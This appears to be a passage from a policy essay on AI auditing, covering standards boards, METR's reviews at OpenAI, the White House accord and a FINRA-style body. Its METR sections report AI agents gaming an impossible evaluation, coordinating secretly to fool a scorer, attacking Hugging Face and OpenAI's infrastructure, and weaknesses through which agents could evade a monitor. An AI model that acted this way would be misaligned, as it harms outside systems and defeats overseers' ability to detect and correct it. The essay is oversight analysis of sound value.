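Even with better access, a thorough compliance review would not establish whether the framework itself is any good. Most of the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored were weak, and a company could follow a weak one perfectly. Reviews could even make frameworks worse, because a company that expects to be held to its commitments has a reason to make them vaguer. A reviewer could discourage this by publishing a list of the commitments that are too vague to check. Homewood and colleagues suggest that reviewers flag such commitments, but do not insist on making the list public.

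### A board to write the rules

In *The necessity of AI audit standards boards*, Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025) point out that written standards for AI go out of date quickly. In less than a year, ChatGPT moved to a new underlying model and became able to interpret and produce images. In early 2023, programs such as AutoGPT began using language models to carry out multi-step plans, a use that audits of the models had not anticipated. They therefore propose a permanent board that would keep revising how auditors examine AI.

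The board would favour broad principles, with detailed guidance that it could change quickly. Manheim and colleagues warn that a numerical limit tends to become a target. If a rule caps a model's score on a risk scale and lowering the score costs money, companies will aim for a score just below the cap.

The proposal compares its board to the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), which regularly issues guidance on new accounting questions. The FASB decides how companies should present their accounts, whereas the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) decides how auditors should check them. AI needs both kinds of rule, because an audit board could set how many training runs to sample, but someone else would still have to decide what counts as adequate monitoring.

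The two proposals disagree about what should happen when an auditor finds a fault. Under *Frontier AI Auditing*, auditors and companies would work together, and a company could fix problems before the results are published. Manheim and colleagues want auditors to report serious failures even after they are fixed, because private fixes hide how the company works and prevent its competitors from learning from the failure. Financial auditing offers a compromise. Companies usually correct the errors auditors find before publishing their accounts, and often only the directors hear about them. But if a serious weakness in a company's financial controls remains at the end of the year, the company has to disclose it even when the accounts are correct. An AI company could likewise correct the omission of a single training run privately, but would have to tell the public if it had no reliable way of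 catching such omissions.

Manheim and colleagues leave companies, auditors and governments to work out the board's funding, membership and powers, which determine whether it stays independent.

### Where the comparison with accounting breaks down

The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* predicts that AI auditors will act like financial accounting firms. They could do so for some of the work. An accountant can confirm a company's cash by writing to its bank, and an AI auditor could ask a cloud provider how much computing power a developer rented. Training logs, access records and minutes of release decisions are also fairly routine evidence.

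Financial auditors mostly examine evidence of things that have already happened. A sale leaves an invoice and a payment that they can check against bank records, and accounting rules determine how the sale is recorded. A claim that an AI model will not help someone build a weapon is about future conversations with millions of people. There is no comparable outside record to check it against, and experts still disagree about how to test it.

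Accountants can also decide which errors are too small to matter. A common starting point is 5% of pre-tax profit, and an auditor who samples enough ordinary transactions can be fairly sure that errors stay below that threshold. AI has no agreed equivalent. One disabled filter might matter more than a thousand missing log entries, and an auditor who finds 99% of sampled safeguards working may still have missed a broken one that an attacker could exploit.

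Accounting is also less settled than this contrast implies, and Enron exploited the unsettled parts. It booked profits on long-term energy contracts using its own estimates of future prices, and its auditor, Andersen, accepted the estimates. Auditors are weakest when a client's claims depend on forecasts and complicated new arrangements, as many of the most important claims about AI safety do. Financial auditors' experience checking invoices and bank balances is therefore a poor guide to how well AI auditors would judge whether a model is safe.

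American accounting also had detailed rules, trained professionals and decades of experience with failed audits before Sarbanes-Oxley added a public inspector, the PCAOB, in 2002. For AI, the rules, the profession and the inspector would all have to be created at about the same time. An AI version of the PCAOB could begin by inspecting audits of record-keeping, security and decision-making, where a second auditor can repeat the work. If it certified judgements about a model's future behaviour before anyone knew how to check them, it would widen the expectations gap.

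Lawmakers could copy one part of Sarbanes-Oxley for AI without an agreed measure of safety. A law could require an AI company's chief executive to certify each year that staff follow the company's safety framework, and make it a crime to knowingly sign a false certificate. Executives would then have good reason to order an internal check before signing. The law would also need to set minimum requirements for these frameworks, or companies could protect their executives by promising less.

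## METR's reviews at OpenAI

In the summer of 2026, two small teams of researchers from the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research worked inside OpenAI. One investigated a break-in by the company's own AI agents, and the other tested how the company watches such agents. Their work gave outsiders the closest look so far at how a frontier developer controls its models, though neither team carried out a full audit of the kind that *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes.

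METR measures what AI models can do and studies the risks they pose. Donations pay for its work. Its named supporters include foundations, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and the Audacious Project, a funding initiative based at TED. According to *METR*, the group's page on the donation site Every.org, it cannot accept gifts from employees of frontier AI companies. It also takes no payment from the companies it assesses, though it accepts free use of their models. *Why donate?* credits independent funding with helping to keep METR's research accurate. This funding model avoids the main fault of Gujarat's old system, in which plants paid their own auditors, but a company still decides whether to give METR access.

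### The break-in at Hugging Face

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs how AI agents at OpenAI began communicating with each other during a test. In early July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, which tests whether AI can exploit flaws in software, and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Some of the tasks turned out to be impossible, and agents looking for a way to cheat found a shared system where they could leave each other messages. By July 13, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

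The agents soon worked out the codes that counted as correct answers. But they believed that the scoring program would also read their transcripts and reject any code they had obtained improperly. OpenAI had never built such a check, but the agents organised large joint projects to fool it. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently to learn how the scorer worked. Agents joined in even though they recognised that the attack fell outside their task.

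### What the investigators could see

On July 28, METR publicly set out what an independent investigation of such an incident should cover. The Decoder reported that METR thought a full investigation could take weeks or months, but a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner. The next day, METR and OpenAI agreed on a narrow investigation. OpenAI at first allowed the investigators two days on its premises, then invited them back twice, for six days in all.

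The agreement listed seven questions, including how the agents had reasoned and whether they had tried to conceal their actions. OpenAI requested the seventh, which was whether the test itself had contributed to the behaviour. The agreement excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, so the investigators could explain what the agents had done but not why the company had failed to stop them. It also excluded how far the agents had compromised security, whether the planned fixes were adequate, and a later episode in which agents compromised OpenAI's own infrastructure.

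The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to ask for data. By the end of their first visit they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected. To estimate how much was missing, they drew a random sample of messages from the agents' message board and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the sampled messages concerned the attack, and the investigators could trace only three. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and traced six. If the transcripts had covered 90% of the activity, the chance of tracing six or fewer would have been about three in a million, so even this small sample showed a serious gap. OpenAI repeated the test on about 300 messages and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity.

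The investigators had already proposed that OpenAI collect broader data. OpenAI had replied that this would take too long, and the investigators had agreed to go ahead as long as they could describe the limitation. After they submitted a draft describing it, OpenAI gathered a much larger set. The final set of about 1,300 transcripts captured just over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board. The right to describe what they had not seen probably helped the investigators, since a report based on a minority of the evidence would have done little for OpenAI's reputation.

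Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, far more than three people could read. Perrigo (2026), in *OpenAI’s Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI*, reports that the investigators used an estimated $400,000 of credits that OpenAI supplied to have AI do much of the analysis. The model they used, GPT-5.6 Sol, was one of the models involved in the incident. OpenAI also raised the usage limit tenfold and switched off filters that had blocked work related to hacking.

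The AI analysts made errors that went unnoticed for some time. One analyst described a plainly malicious act in misleadingly mild terms, and the investigators could not rule out that the model had deceived them. The model may also have shared the agents' blind spots, and OpenAI, the company under investigation, controlled the investigators' tools. Using another developer's model would have reduced both problems, but OpenAI would have had to let a competitor's model read its confidential transcripts.

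OpenAI commented on drafts and could remove any non-public information from the published report. The investigators kept the right to describe the general terms of their access and to state whether OpenAI had removed anything important. They stated that it had removed nothing important except where they noted it. Their private version had more than 100 direct excerpts of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI limited them to 30 in the published report, so they paraphrased some of the others.

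Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that they worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this affected their judgement calls during editing and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions. The admission is useful because evaluators who depend on invitations seldom write publicly about this pressure.

### Three weeks testing the monitor

The other review had started before the investigation and overlapped with it. From July 21 to August 11, one researcher from each nonprofit tested OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents. In this system, an AI model reviews what the agents do and flags signs of misalignment (behaviour that the company did not intend) for people to check. The METR researcher, David Rein, had done a similar three-week exercise at Anthropic. METR (2026) reported in March that he had found several new weaknesses there,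 none of which severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's risk report.

Rein and Kaufman (2026) explain in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* that they could read OpenAI's internal code and documents, as well as the monitor's instructions and settings, and that they interviewed about a dozen researchers and engineers. Constantin (2026) adds in *Agents could have slipped past the OpenAI monitoring system* that the reviewers worked on OpenAI's devices, which never left the premises, and had an escort on site. They wrote a 61-page report for OpenAI's staff. The public received a separate account on October 22, ten weeks after the testing ended, from which OpenAI had removed the details of at least one serious weakness. The redaction seems justified, since publishing a way to evade a monitor could help an AI model evade it, but it prevents outsiders from judging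 how serious the weakness was.

The researchers estimated that between 75% and 94% of the agent activity from OpenAI's strongest models was eligible for monitoring. For internal coding agents the figure was 99.2%, but a fault left about a tenth of the eligible activity unmonitored from May to July. OpenAI's staff noticed the fault before the review and fixed it during the review. The researchers also found several ways an agent could, in principle, avoid or disable the monitor. One of them could have hidden hundreds of recent actions, according to Reuters' *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* (2026).

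When the review began, the monitor did not cover reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns by trial and error and has many chances to do something nobody intended. Extending an existing monitor to these runs is mainly a matter of adoption, and an outsider with access can discover the omission by asking what the monitor covers. Making the monitor secure against a capable agent is harder. METR wants such systems to "withstand deliberate, strategic, and sustained attacks", and nobody has yet shown how to guarantee that.

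OpenAI told METR that it had since patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards. METR has not evaluated that claim. On October 29, a week after METR's publication, OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) stated that the company now monitors every reinforcement learning run and every evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

A threshold based on capability, unlike a rule about "major training runs", covers short experiments on powerful models. It also covers evaluations, where the Hugging Face attack began. But it leaves out weaker models, probably including GPT-5.6 Sol, and somebody has to judge how capable a model is before its training has finished. The statement is also OpenAI's own account, and an auditor would need OpenAI's permission to check it against the computing cluster's records.

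### How much credit the review deserves

OpenAI had other reasons to improve its monitoring, and the order of events in 2026 makes them hard to separate from the review.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 8–13 | Agents set up their message board and attack Hugging Face |
| July 13–19 | Agents compromise OpenAI's own infrastructure |
| July 20 | OpenAI describes new monitoring for a long-running model |
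| July 21 | The review of OpenAI's monitoring begins |
| August 26 | METR publishes its investigation of the attack |
| September 16 | OpenAI announces a voluntary framework for disclosing misalignment |
| September 28 | OpenAI calls for safety documentation before frontier training runs continue |
| October 22 | METR publishes its review of the monitoring |
| October 29 | OpenAI says it monitors all reinforcement learning runs above its threshold |

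The July 20 entry shows that OpenAI had begun to act before the reviewers arrived. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains that OpenAI had paused internal access to the model after failures that its existing tests had not caught. The company restored limited access only after adding monitoring that follows an agent's whole course of action. Rein and Kaufman also note that OpenAI was changing its wider monitoring system during their review, and they did not assess those changes.

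OpenAI's later announcements are consistent with this. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* came with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour by OpenAI's models. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that structured safety documentation should be a requirement for continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It would have been awkward for OpenAI to hold that position while leaving such runs unmonitored. Public criticism of the break-in and the risk of legal action added pressure, although California did not sue until November.

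The review deserves the most credit for the patches to weaknesses that METR describes as novel, since OpenAI's staff had apparently not found them, and little for the fault that staff had already noticed. Its role in extending the monitor to reinforcement learning is harder to judge. OpenAI's engineers must have known which runs their monitor covered, so the reviewers probably told them nothing new about that, though the public learned it on October 22. The review may have hastened the extension or only its announcement.

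Two internal records could settle much of this: OpenAI's engineering plans from before July 21, and the date on which it switched on the monitor for each type of run. If the plans already set a deadline and the company met it, the review made little difference to the coverage. If reinforcement learning appeared in the plans only in August, the review would be a more likely cause, though the break-in could still explain the change. In the adoption formula, the break-in raised B, because OpenAI had seen the harm that unmonitored agents could do to it. The review raised q, the chance that someone would detect an omission, but METR could not penalize OpenAI for what it found.

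### Access by invitation

Both reviews went well beyond ordinary industry practice, which the Frontier Model Forum described in its 2025 report on outside assessments. Its member companies first test whether a model has dangerous abilities. If it does, they check whether their safeguards reduce the risk enough to continue training or release the model. Outsiders may help at either stage. Developers bring them in "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals", which the developers themselves choose. The Forum acknowledged that no technical standards existed for these tests and that few organisations could run them rigorously and securely.

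These assessments usually cover one model at a time. An assessor might rerun a developer's test because the result fell just below a danger threshold, or judge whether the evidence supports the developer's conclusion. The Forum warns that some results may be impossible to reproduce without exposing company secrets. Even a good assessment of this kind would not have revealed that OpenAI left its reinforcement learning runs unmonitored. The October review is what the Forum calls robustness testing, in which outsiders choose their own methods, but Rein and Kaufman used theirs on the company's internal systems. An investigation after an incident fits none of the Forum's three types.

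METR's reviews still shared the main limits of ordinary practice. OpenAI chose to let the researchers in, kept them under confidentiality terms and could redact what they published. It also has no obligation to invite them back to check whether it fixed the problems they found. INPO's inspectors, by contrast, return to every American nuclear site about every two years, whether or not the last visit went well.

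Other developers have accepted similar scrutiny. METR's *Updates* lists reviews in October and November of two sections of Anthropic's latest risk report. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in METR's first Frontier Risk Report, a pilot assessment of the risk of AI agents used inside these companies going rogue. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, the three companies that failed the Future of Life Institute's index, did not take part. METR has invited other developers to get in touch, but a company with something to hide can ignore the invitation. Even Gujarat's compulsory audits seem to have missed some of the dirtiest plants.

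### If OpenAI had refused

METR has no legal power to enter a company, demand records or stop a training run. If OpenAI had refused to let it investigate the attack, the public would have had to rely mainly on the company's own report and conference talk. Hugging Face could describe what reached its servers, but not what the agents had written to each other beforehand.

thezvi (2026), in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, gives some idea of what would have been lost. The blogger credited OpenAI's report with one important new fact and some sensible plans, but found that it left most of the open questions unanswered and showed little self-reflection. METR's report struck him as far more revealing. This is one reader's judgement, and METR's investigation informed OpenAI's report too, so without METR the company's version might have been thinner still.

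Refusing the investigation would have hurt OpenAI much more than declining the monitoring review. The break-in was already public, METR had just called for an outside investigation, and METR could have announced OpenAI's refusal. If OpenAI had declined the monitoring review, few outsiders would have known. The omission of reinforcement learning runs could then have stayed private until OpenAI mentioned it or an employee leaked it.

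The National Transportation Safety Board investigates American plane crashes whether or not the airline agrees. An equivalent power for serious AI incidents would have let investigators ask why OpenAI's safeguards failed, a question the July 29 agreement excluded. It would also have removed the worry that Wijk and colleagues describe, because investigators could not lose the next investigation by writing a harsh report.

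## The White House accord and its auditor deadline

METR could examine OpenAI only because the company allowed it. On September 29, 2026, executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI (now part of SpaceX) and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The six companies promised to make some outside scrutiny routine. Trump had ordered federal agencies that day to call AI "super intelligence".

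Before the accord, Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models entered other organisations' systems without permission, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed test incidents of their own, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). The accord creates no legal duties, though Trump called it "morally binding". He told reporters that AI firms should police themselves.

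### The four layers

The text takes up one page, plus a page of signatures. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reproduces most of it. Each company promises four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor the abilities and alignment of its models during training and deployment. They cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should ensure that models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
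2. An internal team makes sure that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended".
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the staff who run the controls and from the internal and external auditors. It also has to make sure that the company fixes any problems.

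Banks have long organised their risk controls in a similar way. To monitor training runs, one team would operate the monitor, a second would check that it covered every run, and the outside auditor would recheck a sample. The directors would hear from all three, so they would notice if the first team claimed full coverage and the auditor found gaps.

### Internal audit

The second of these jobs is internal audit, in which employees check whether their colleagues follow the company's rules. It is standard in banking but appears to be rare in AI, judging by the scores from Stelling and colleagues. Internal auditors can read confidential records without a special agreement, and they work there year-round. At OpenAI, an internal auditor who noticed that the monitor left out reinforcement learning would have had a duty to report it to the directors.

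Internal auditors also depend on the company for their pay and careers, so they need a way to bypass executives who don't want to hear from them. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (recounted in Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

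In a well-run bank, the chief internal auditor reports to a board committee that has a say in hiring and firing them, and the audit team does not test controls it built. Of these safeguards, the accord provides only the reporting line. It has no rule on who appoints the internal team or whether its members can check their own work. It also makes the team responsible for getting problems fixed, so it could end up auditing its own fixes.

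The board committee may not be very independent either. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes and can replace any director. OpenAI set up a board safety committee in 2024, two years before its agents attacked Hugging Face.

### The dates agreed in December

The accord originally had no deadlines. In October, Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, with the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission at its head, according to Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reported that it told AI companies to report incidents. On December 3 the task force met the six companies and agreed on dates, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out:

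| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

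A company could meet the first of these deadlines by renaming its existing safety team, because monitoring a model's safety is different from checking the people who monitor it.

The dates are also in an odd order, with the auditor arriving up to a month before the standards. An early start would let the auditor point out weaknesses in the drafts, but an auditor who helps write the standards will later judge its own work, as Andersen did at Enron. The board meeting is only an aim, and the directors may have no audit to discuss, since the companies set no date for finishing one.

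No appointments had come to light by early December. Neither *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, nor Stan's article of December 6 names an auditor that any of the six companies has hired under the accord. Some companies already have outside reviews to build on. Anthropic, for example, might offer more work like METR's recent reviews of its risk report as its external audit. Since METR works unpaid, it is unclear whether it would count as "hired", though the accord itself only asks companies to "partner with" an auditor or evaluator.

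The others had four weeks from the meeting to find an auditor, and specialists are scarce. Some of the six will probably turn to large accounting or cybersecurity firms, which have more staff.

### What the accord leaves open

The accord's biggest gap is that auditors check whether controls operate "as intended", which measures each company against its own intentions. A company that intends to monitor only its largest training runs passes if it does so. The clause on hacking is stronger because it describes an outcome. If a model breaks into someone else's network, the controls have failed, whatever the company intended. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards and best practices, but the January deadline covers only each company's internal standards.

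The accord also does not define who may carry out the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, as Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO*. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise through assessments of very different rigour. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance and could win business if the rules favoured accredited assessors. The criticism still holds up, since anyone can check it against the one-page text. Desai's proposed remedies include minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial ties and independent review of the assessors' work. These are sensible, but if "qualified" came to mean already accredited, the rules could shut out small research groups that know the models better. Desai acknowledges that technical evaluators and assurance professionals each lack some of the necessary expertise.

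The accord gives the auditor no right to see particular models, logs or staff. It does not require anyone to publish the findings, and it has no rule on who pays. The word "hire" suggests that each company will choose and pay its own auditor, as plants did under Gujarat's old system.

A company that misses a deadline faces no stated penalty. The Federal Trade Commission might still have a role, because it can sue companies that deceive consumers and has brought such cases over broken privacy promises. A company that advertised an independent audit it had never commissioned could face a similar suit. But the commission would have to choose to bring the case, and the administration has shown little interest in that. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that on the day of the signing, the vice president praised working with AI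 companies instead of regulating them.

The government has a possible conflict of interest too. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that Greg Brockman, who signed for OpenAI, and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with the president. The accord relies on government officials for any pressure on the companies, though the donation does not show that those officials would go easy on OpenAI.

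### An auditor who finds a serious fault

Suppose a company hires an auditor in late December. In March the auditor finds that AI agents in some training runs can reach the internet, and that the monitor does not cover those runs.

The company might reply that its internal standards cover only runs above a certain size, so the controls are working as intended. The auditor could answer that under the accord, companies are supposed to make sure their models do not access outside systems in unintended ways, but nobody has the job of settling the disagreement.

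The accord is more useful at the next step, because the board committee has to receive the auditor's report and make sure the company fixes the problem. Executives who withheld the report would be breaking the company's promise. These duties also give the directors a personal reason to act, because shareholders of American companies can sue directors who knowingly ignore serious warnings, though such cases rarely succeed.

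But the accord sets no time limit for the repair. The company does not have to stop the runs in the meantime or let the auditor test the fix. It does not have to tell the public, its customers or the other five signatories. The task force has told companies to report incidents, but a company could argue that a gap in monitoring is not an incident until an agent uses it.

The company could also replace the auditor. When an American public company dismisses its financial auditor, it must tell investors within four business days and describe any recent disagreements. The accord has no such rule. If the AI company dropped its auditor in April and hired a more agreeable one in May, it would still have met the December deadline, and outsiders might never learn why the first auditor left.

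### Whether a voluntary pledge can change practice

The accord's clearest advantage is speed. Its last deadline is four months after the signing, whereas the Senate did not fast-track its AI safety bills and an order to create a public-private standards body has stalled.

Signing up six companies at once also reduces the fear of losing ground to rivals. In the earlier example with five developers, a company that trusted all four rivals to follow the practice would follow it too, even with no penalty. A joint pledge can create that trust. But if one rival broke the pledge, the practice would cost each of the others $4 million, which is all it is worth to them, and they might drop it one by one. With an expected penalty of $3 million, the pledge could hold even if two companies broke it.

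The companies therefore need to know whether their rivals are keeping the pledge, but they learn very little about this under the accord because each auditor reports to the directors of the company it audits. A published summary would help the other signatories as much as the public. Some competitors, including Microsoft, Amazon and the Chinese developers, are not part of the accord.

The accord could make the most difference at xAI, which did not take part in METR's pilot risk assessment. OpenAI and Anthropic had already let outside reviewers in, so hiring an auditor will be a smaller change for them.

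Supporters can also argue that the accord prepares the way for a law. It states that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters that it was only "a start". Congress would find it easier to require audits that six companies already commission, and could then add what the accord lacks, such as rights of access and penalties.

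The accord could just as easily delay a law by making one seem unnecessary. Basu contrasts Amodei's caution with the reaction of David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, who treated the accord as if it had achieved its goal. Some states are writing audits into law anyway, but a company that opposes a federal requirement can now point to its voluntary auditor.

The patchy record of earlier pledges, including those the White House secured in 2023, is discouraging. Unlike the 2023 commitments, this accord has outsiders who check each company and officials who came back two months later to ask for dates. The follow-up may matter more than it seems, because a company that expects another meeting has a reason to make progress before then.

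All six companies will probably meet the auditor deadline, since hiring an auditor is easy to announce and cheap for companies of this size. The internal standards due in January will be more informative if the companies publish them, because outsiders could see whether they are specific enough that a company could fail to meet them.

### The Paris Call

On November 9, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. OpenAI and Anthropic signed both the Paris Call and the White House accord. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the call, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026).

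Signatories to the Paris Call promise outside testing "where appropriate", so a signatory could decide that testing was not appropriate for a particular model. The accord has no such exception, and its auditor now has a start date, while the Paris Call sets no deadlines. But the auditor only has to check the company's controls, so a company could satisfy the accord without any outsider testing its models for dangerous abilities.

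The Paris Call is stronger than the accord on sharing information. Its signatories promise to share alerts about serious incidents, which could let a developer close a gap before its own agents find it. The accord's four layers don't require a company to send its reports beyond its own board.

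## A standards body run by the AI companies on the FINRA model

Under the White House accord, each company measures itself against its own standards and reports to its own board. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also planning a joint body that would write common standards. They are modelling it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that polices American stockbrokers.

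### How FINRA works

FINRA is a self-regulatory organisation funded by the brokerage industry. It makes and enforces the industry's rules under the supervision of a public agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Thomas (2026) explains in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* that the SEC has governed financial markets through such bodies since 1934.

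Every US brokerage firm has to belong to FINRA to trade securities, and there is no rival body to join, so a firm that resents a ruling cannot withhold its fees without leaving the business. Fees from the more than 3,000 member firms support a budget of $1.3 billion, almost as large as the SEC's.

FINRA's rules cover matters such as how brokers treat customers, supervise staff and keep records. To rewrite a rule, FINRA must invite public comment and get the SEC's approval, which often takes a few months. Minor changes take effect immediately, but the SEC has 60 days to reverse them. The SEC also sets requirements for FINRA's board, and most directors must be independent of the industry.

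FINRA's staff examine members and investigate suspected violations. An examiner can ask a firm for records of who reviewed its brokers' trades, much as an AI auditor could ask who read the alerts from a training run. FINRA can fine a firm, make it repay customers, suspend it or bar it permanently. The firm can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court.

### FINRA's record

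Like nuclear peer review, FINRA covers its whole industry, so there are no outside firms to compare its members with. The evidence on FINRA therefore consists mostly of criticism, scandals and the SEC's judgement.

*A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) collects several complaints about FINRA. Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused it of favouring the firms that fund it over investors. Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, has said that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional multimillion-dollar fine than to comply. That means S in the adoption formula is too small. If FINRA caught and punished half of all lapses, a fine would have to exceed $12 million to deter a firm that could save $6 million by breaking a rule.

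FINRA has also been slow to use its powers. It gained the power to label high-risk firms "restricted" as a warning to investors, but labeled none in the first year. SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises securities litigation firms, did its own analysis of public records and identified at least 13 firms that it thought deserved the label.

In a 2019 paper, the economists Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru found that 7% of American financial advisers had a record of misconduct. About half of advisers lost their jobs after misconduct, and 44% of those found another job in the industry within a year. The researchers could count these cases because FINRA publishes brokers' disciplinary histories. AI companies are far less open. But FINRA's supervision still leaves many repeat offenders in business.

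Scandals have led to reforms. In 1994 researchers noticed that dealers on the Nasdaq stock market almost never quoted certain prices, which kept their profit on each trade high. The SEC then required more public representation on governing boards. After Bernie Madoff's fraud, FINRA created an office for whistleblowers. The SEC had also missed the fraud, despite receiving detailed warnings, so two layers of oversight did not help investors.

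Thomas reports that the SEC has compared self-regulation with other designs and consistently found that the expertise, flexibility and low cost of self-regulation outweigh its weaknesses. The SEC has a stake in this conclusion, since without FINRA it would have to examine thousands of brokerages itself. Still, a public agency with a similar budget might not do better.

### The Hassabis proposal

Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a FINRA for AI on July 14, 2026. Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, describes how it would work:

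1. The body picks a set of benchmarks, which are standard tests of ability, and sets thresholds on them. A model that reaches the thresholds is "Frontier-class", whether it is open or closed and whichever country it comes from. Other models are exempt.
2. Developers voluntarily share frontier models with the body for review up to 30 days before release.
3. The body tests each model for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biology, and for signs of deception. Federal agencies and national laboratories help with tests that bear on national security. The body updates the tests regularly, perhaps every quarter, and eventually writes its own tests that developers have not seen.
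4. Once the process has proved "effective and robust", a frontier model has to pass before anyone can deploy it in the United States.
5. After release, developers work with the body to fix critical weaknesses. If the danger becomes serious enough, the body could coordinate a slowdown among them.

Industry would provide most of the money, because the body would need expensive staff and a lot of computing power. In Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, Hassabis adds that most of the board would be independent and the body would answer to the US government.

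The phrase "up to 30 days" sets a maximum but no minimum, so a developer could hand over its model two days before release and still be taking part. Hassabis also doesn't say who decides when the process is good enough to become compulsory. If the developers had a say, they could keep finding reasons to wait. Kahn reports that Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, criticised the plan for being voluntary and called for "a clear and precise roadmap" to mandatory review.

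A bigger problem is that the body would review a model only when its developer is ready to sell it, which is too late to prevent incidents that happen earlier. OpenAI's agents, for example, attacked Hugging Face during an internal test.

The proposal also differs from FINRA in what it checks. The Next Web's *Every binding AI review Washington has proposed has come back voluntary* cites Politico's point that FINRA has little to do with approving new investment products. It mainly polices how firms behave. Hassabis would do nearly the opposite, making product testing compulsory but only encouraging developers to secure their systems, vet key staff and fund safety research. An auditor can check those practices against records more reliably than a tester can show that a model is safe, so the compulsory part of the plan rests on weaker evidence.

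### From a federal body to a private one

Others had suggested the idea before Hassabis did. Brookings' *With AI, we need both competition and safety* had cited FINRA as inspiration for enforceable AI standards, and in April 2026 Thomas suggested turning the Frontier Model Forum into a self-regulatory organisation under a new federal agency. Hassabis made his proposal just after the government had used an export-control order to freeze Anthropic's most powerful models. Anthropic spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release with no established procedure, which gave developers a new reason to want predictable rules.

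OpenAI's Sam Altman and xAI's Elon Musk both praised the essay. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) notes that Altman had his own plan for an international body modelled on the nuclear watchdog, and that Anthropic's Dario Amodei preferred a federal agency able to block releases. Three days after the essay appeared, Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed sources, that the White House was considering a version of the proposed standards body under the SEC.

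Opposition grew in August. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta argued publicly that delaying a model by even a month would risk America's lead over China. According to Politico's anonymous sources, he also raised concerns in a phone call with President Trump. One source said he opposed the plan, while another said he only asked for appointees who shared Trump's light-touch approach. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had at first seen merit in Hassabis's idea but was now promoting a voluntary scheme like Hollywood's film ratings.

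The draft executive order stalled, and the White House reportedly told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves first. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* and Gold's *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (2026) both cited unnamed people who described talks between the three companies. OpenAI then confirmed on September 15 that it was working with the other two on a body inspired by Hassabis's proposal, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

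Almost all the more specific details come from anonymous sources in The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, published on September 24. The sources said the three companies would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Its tentative name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

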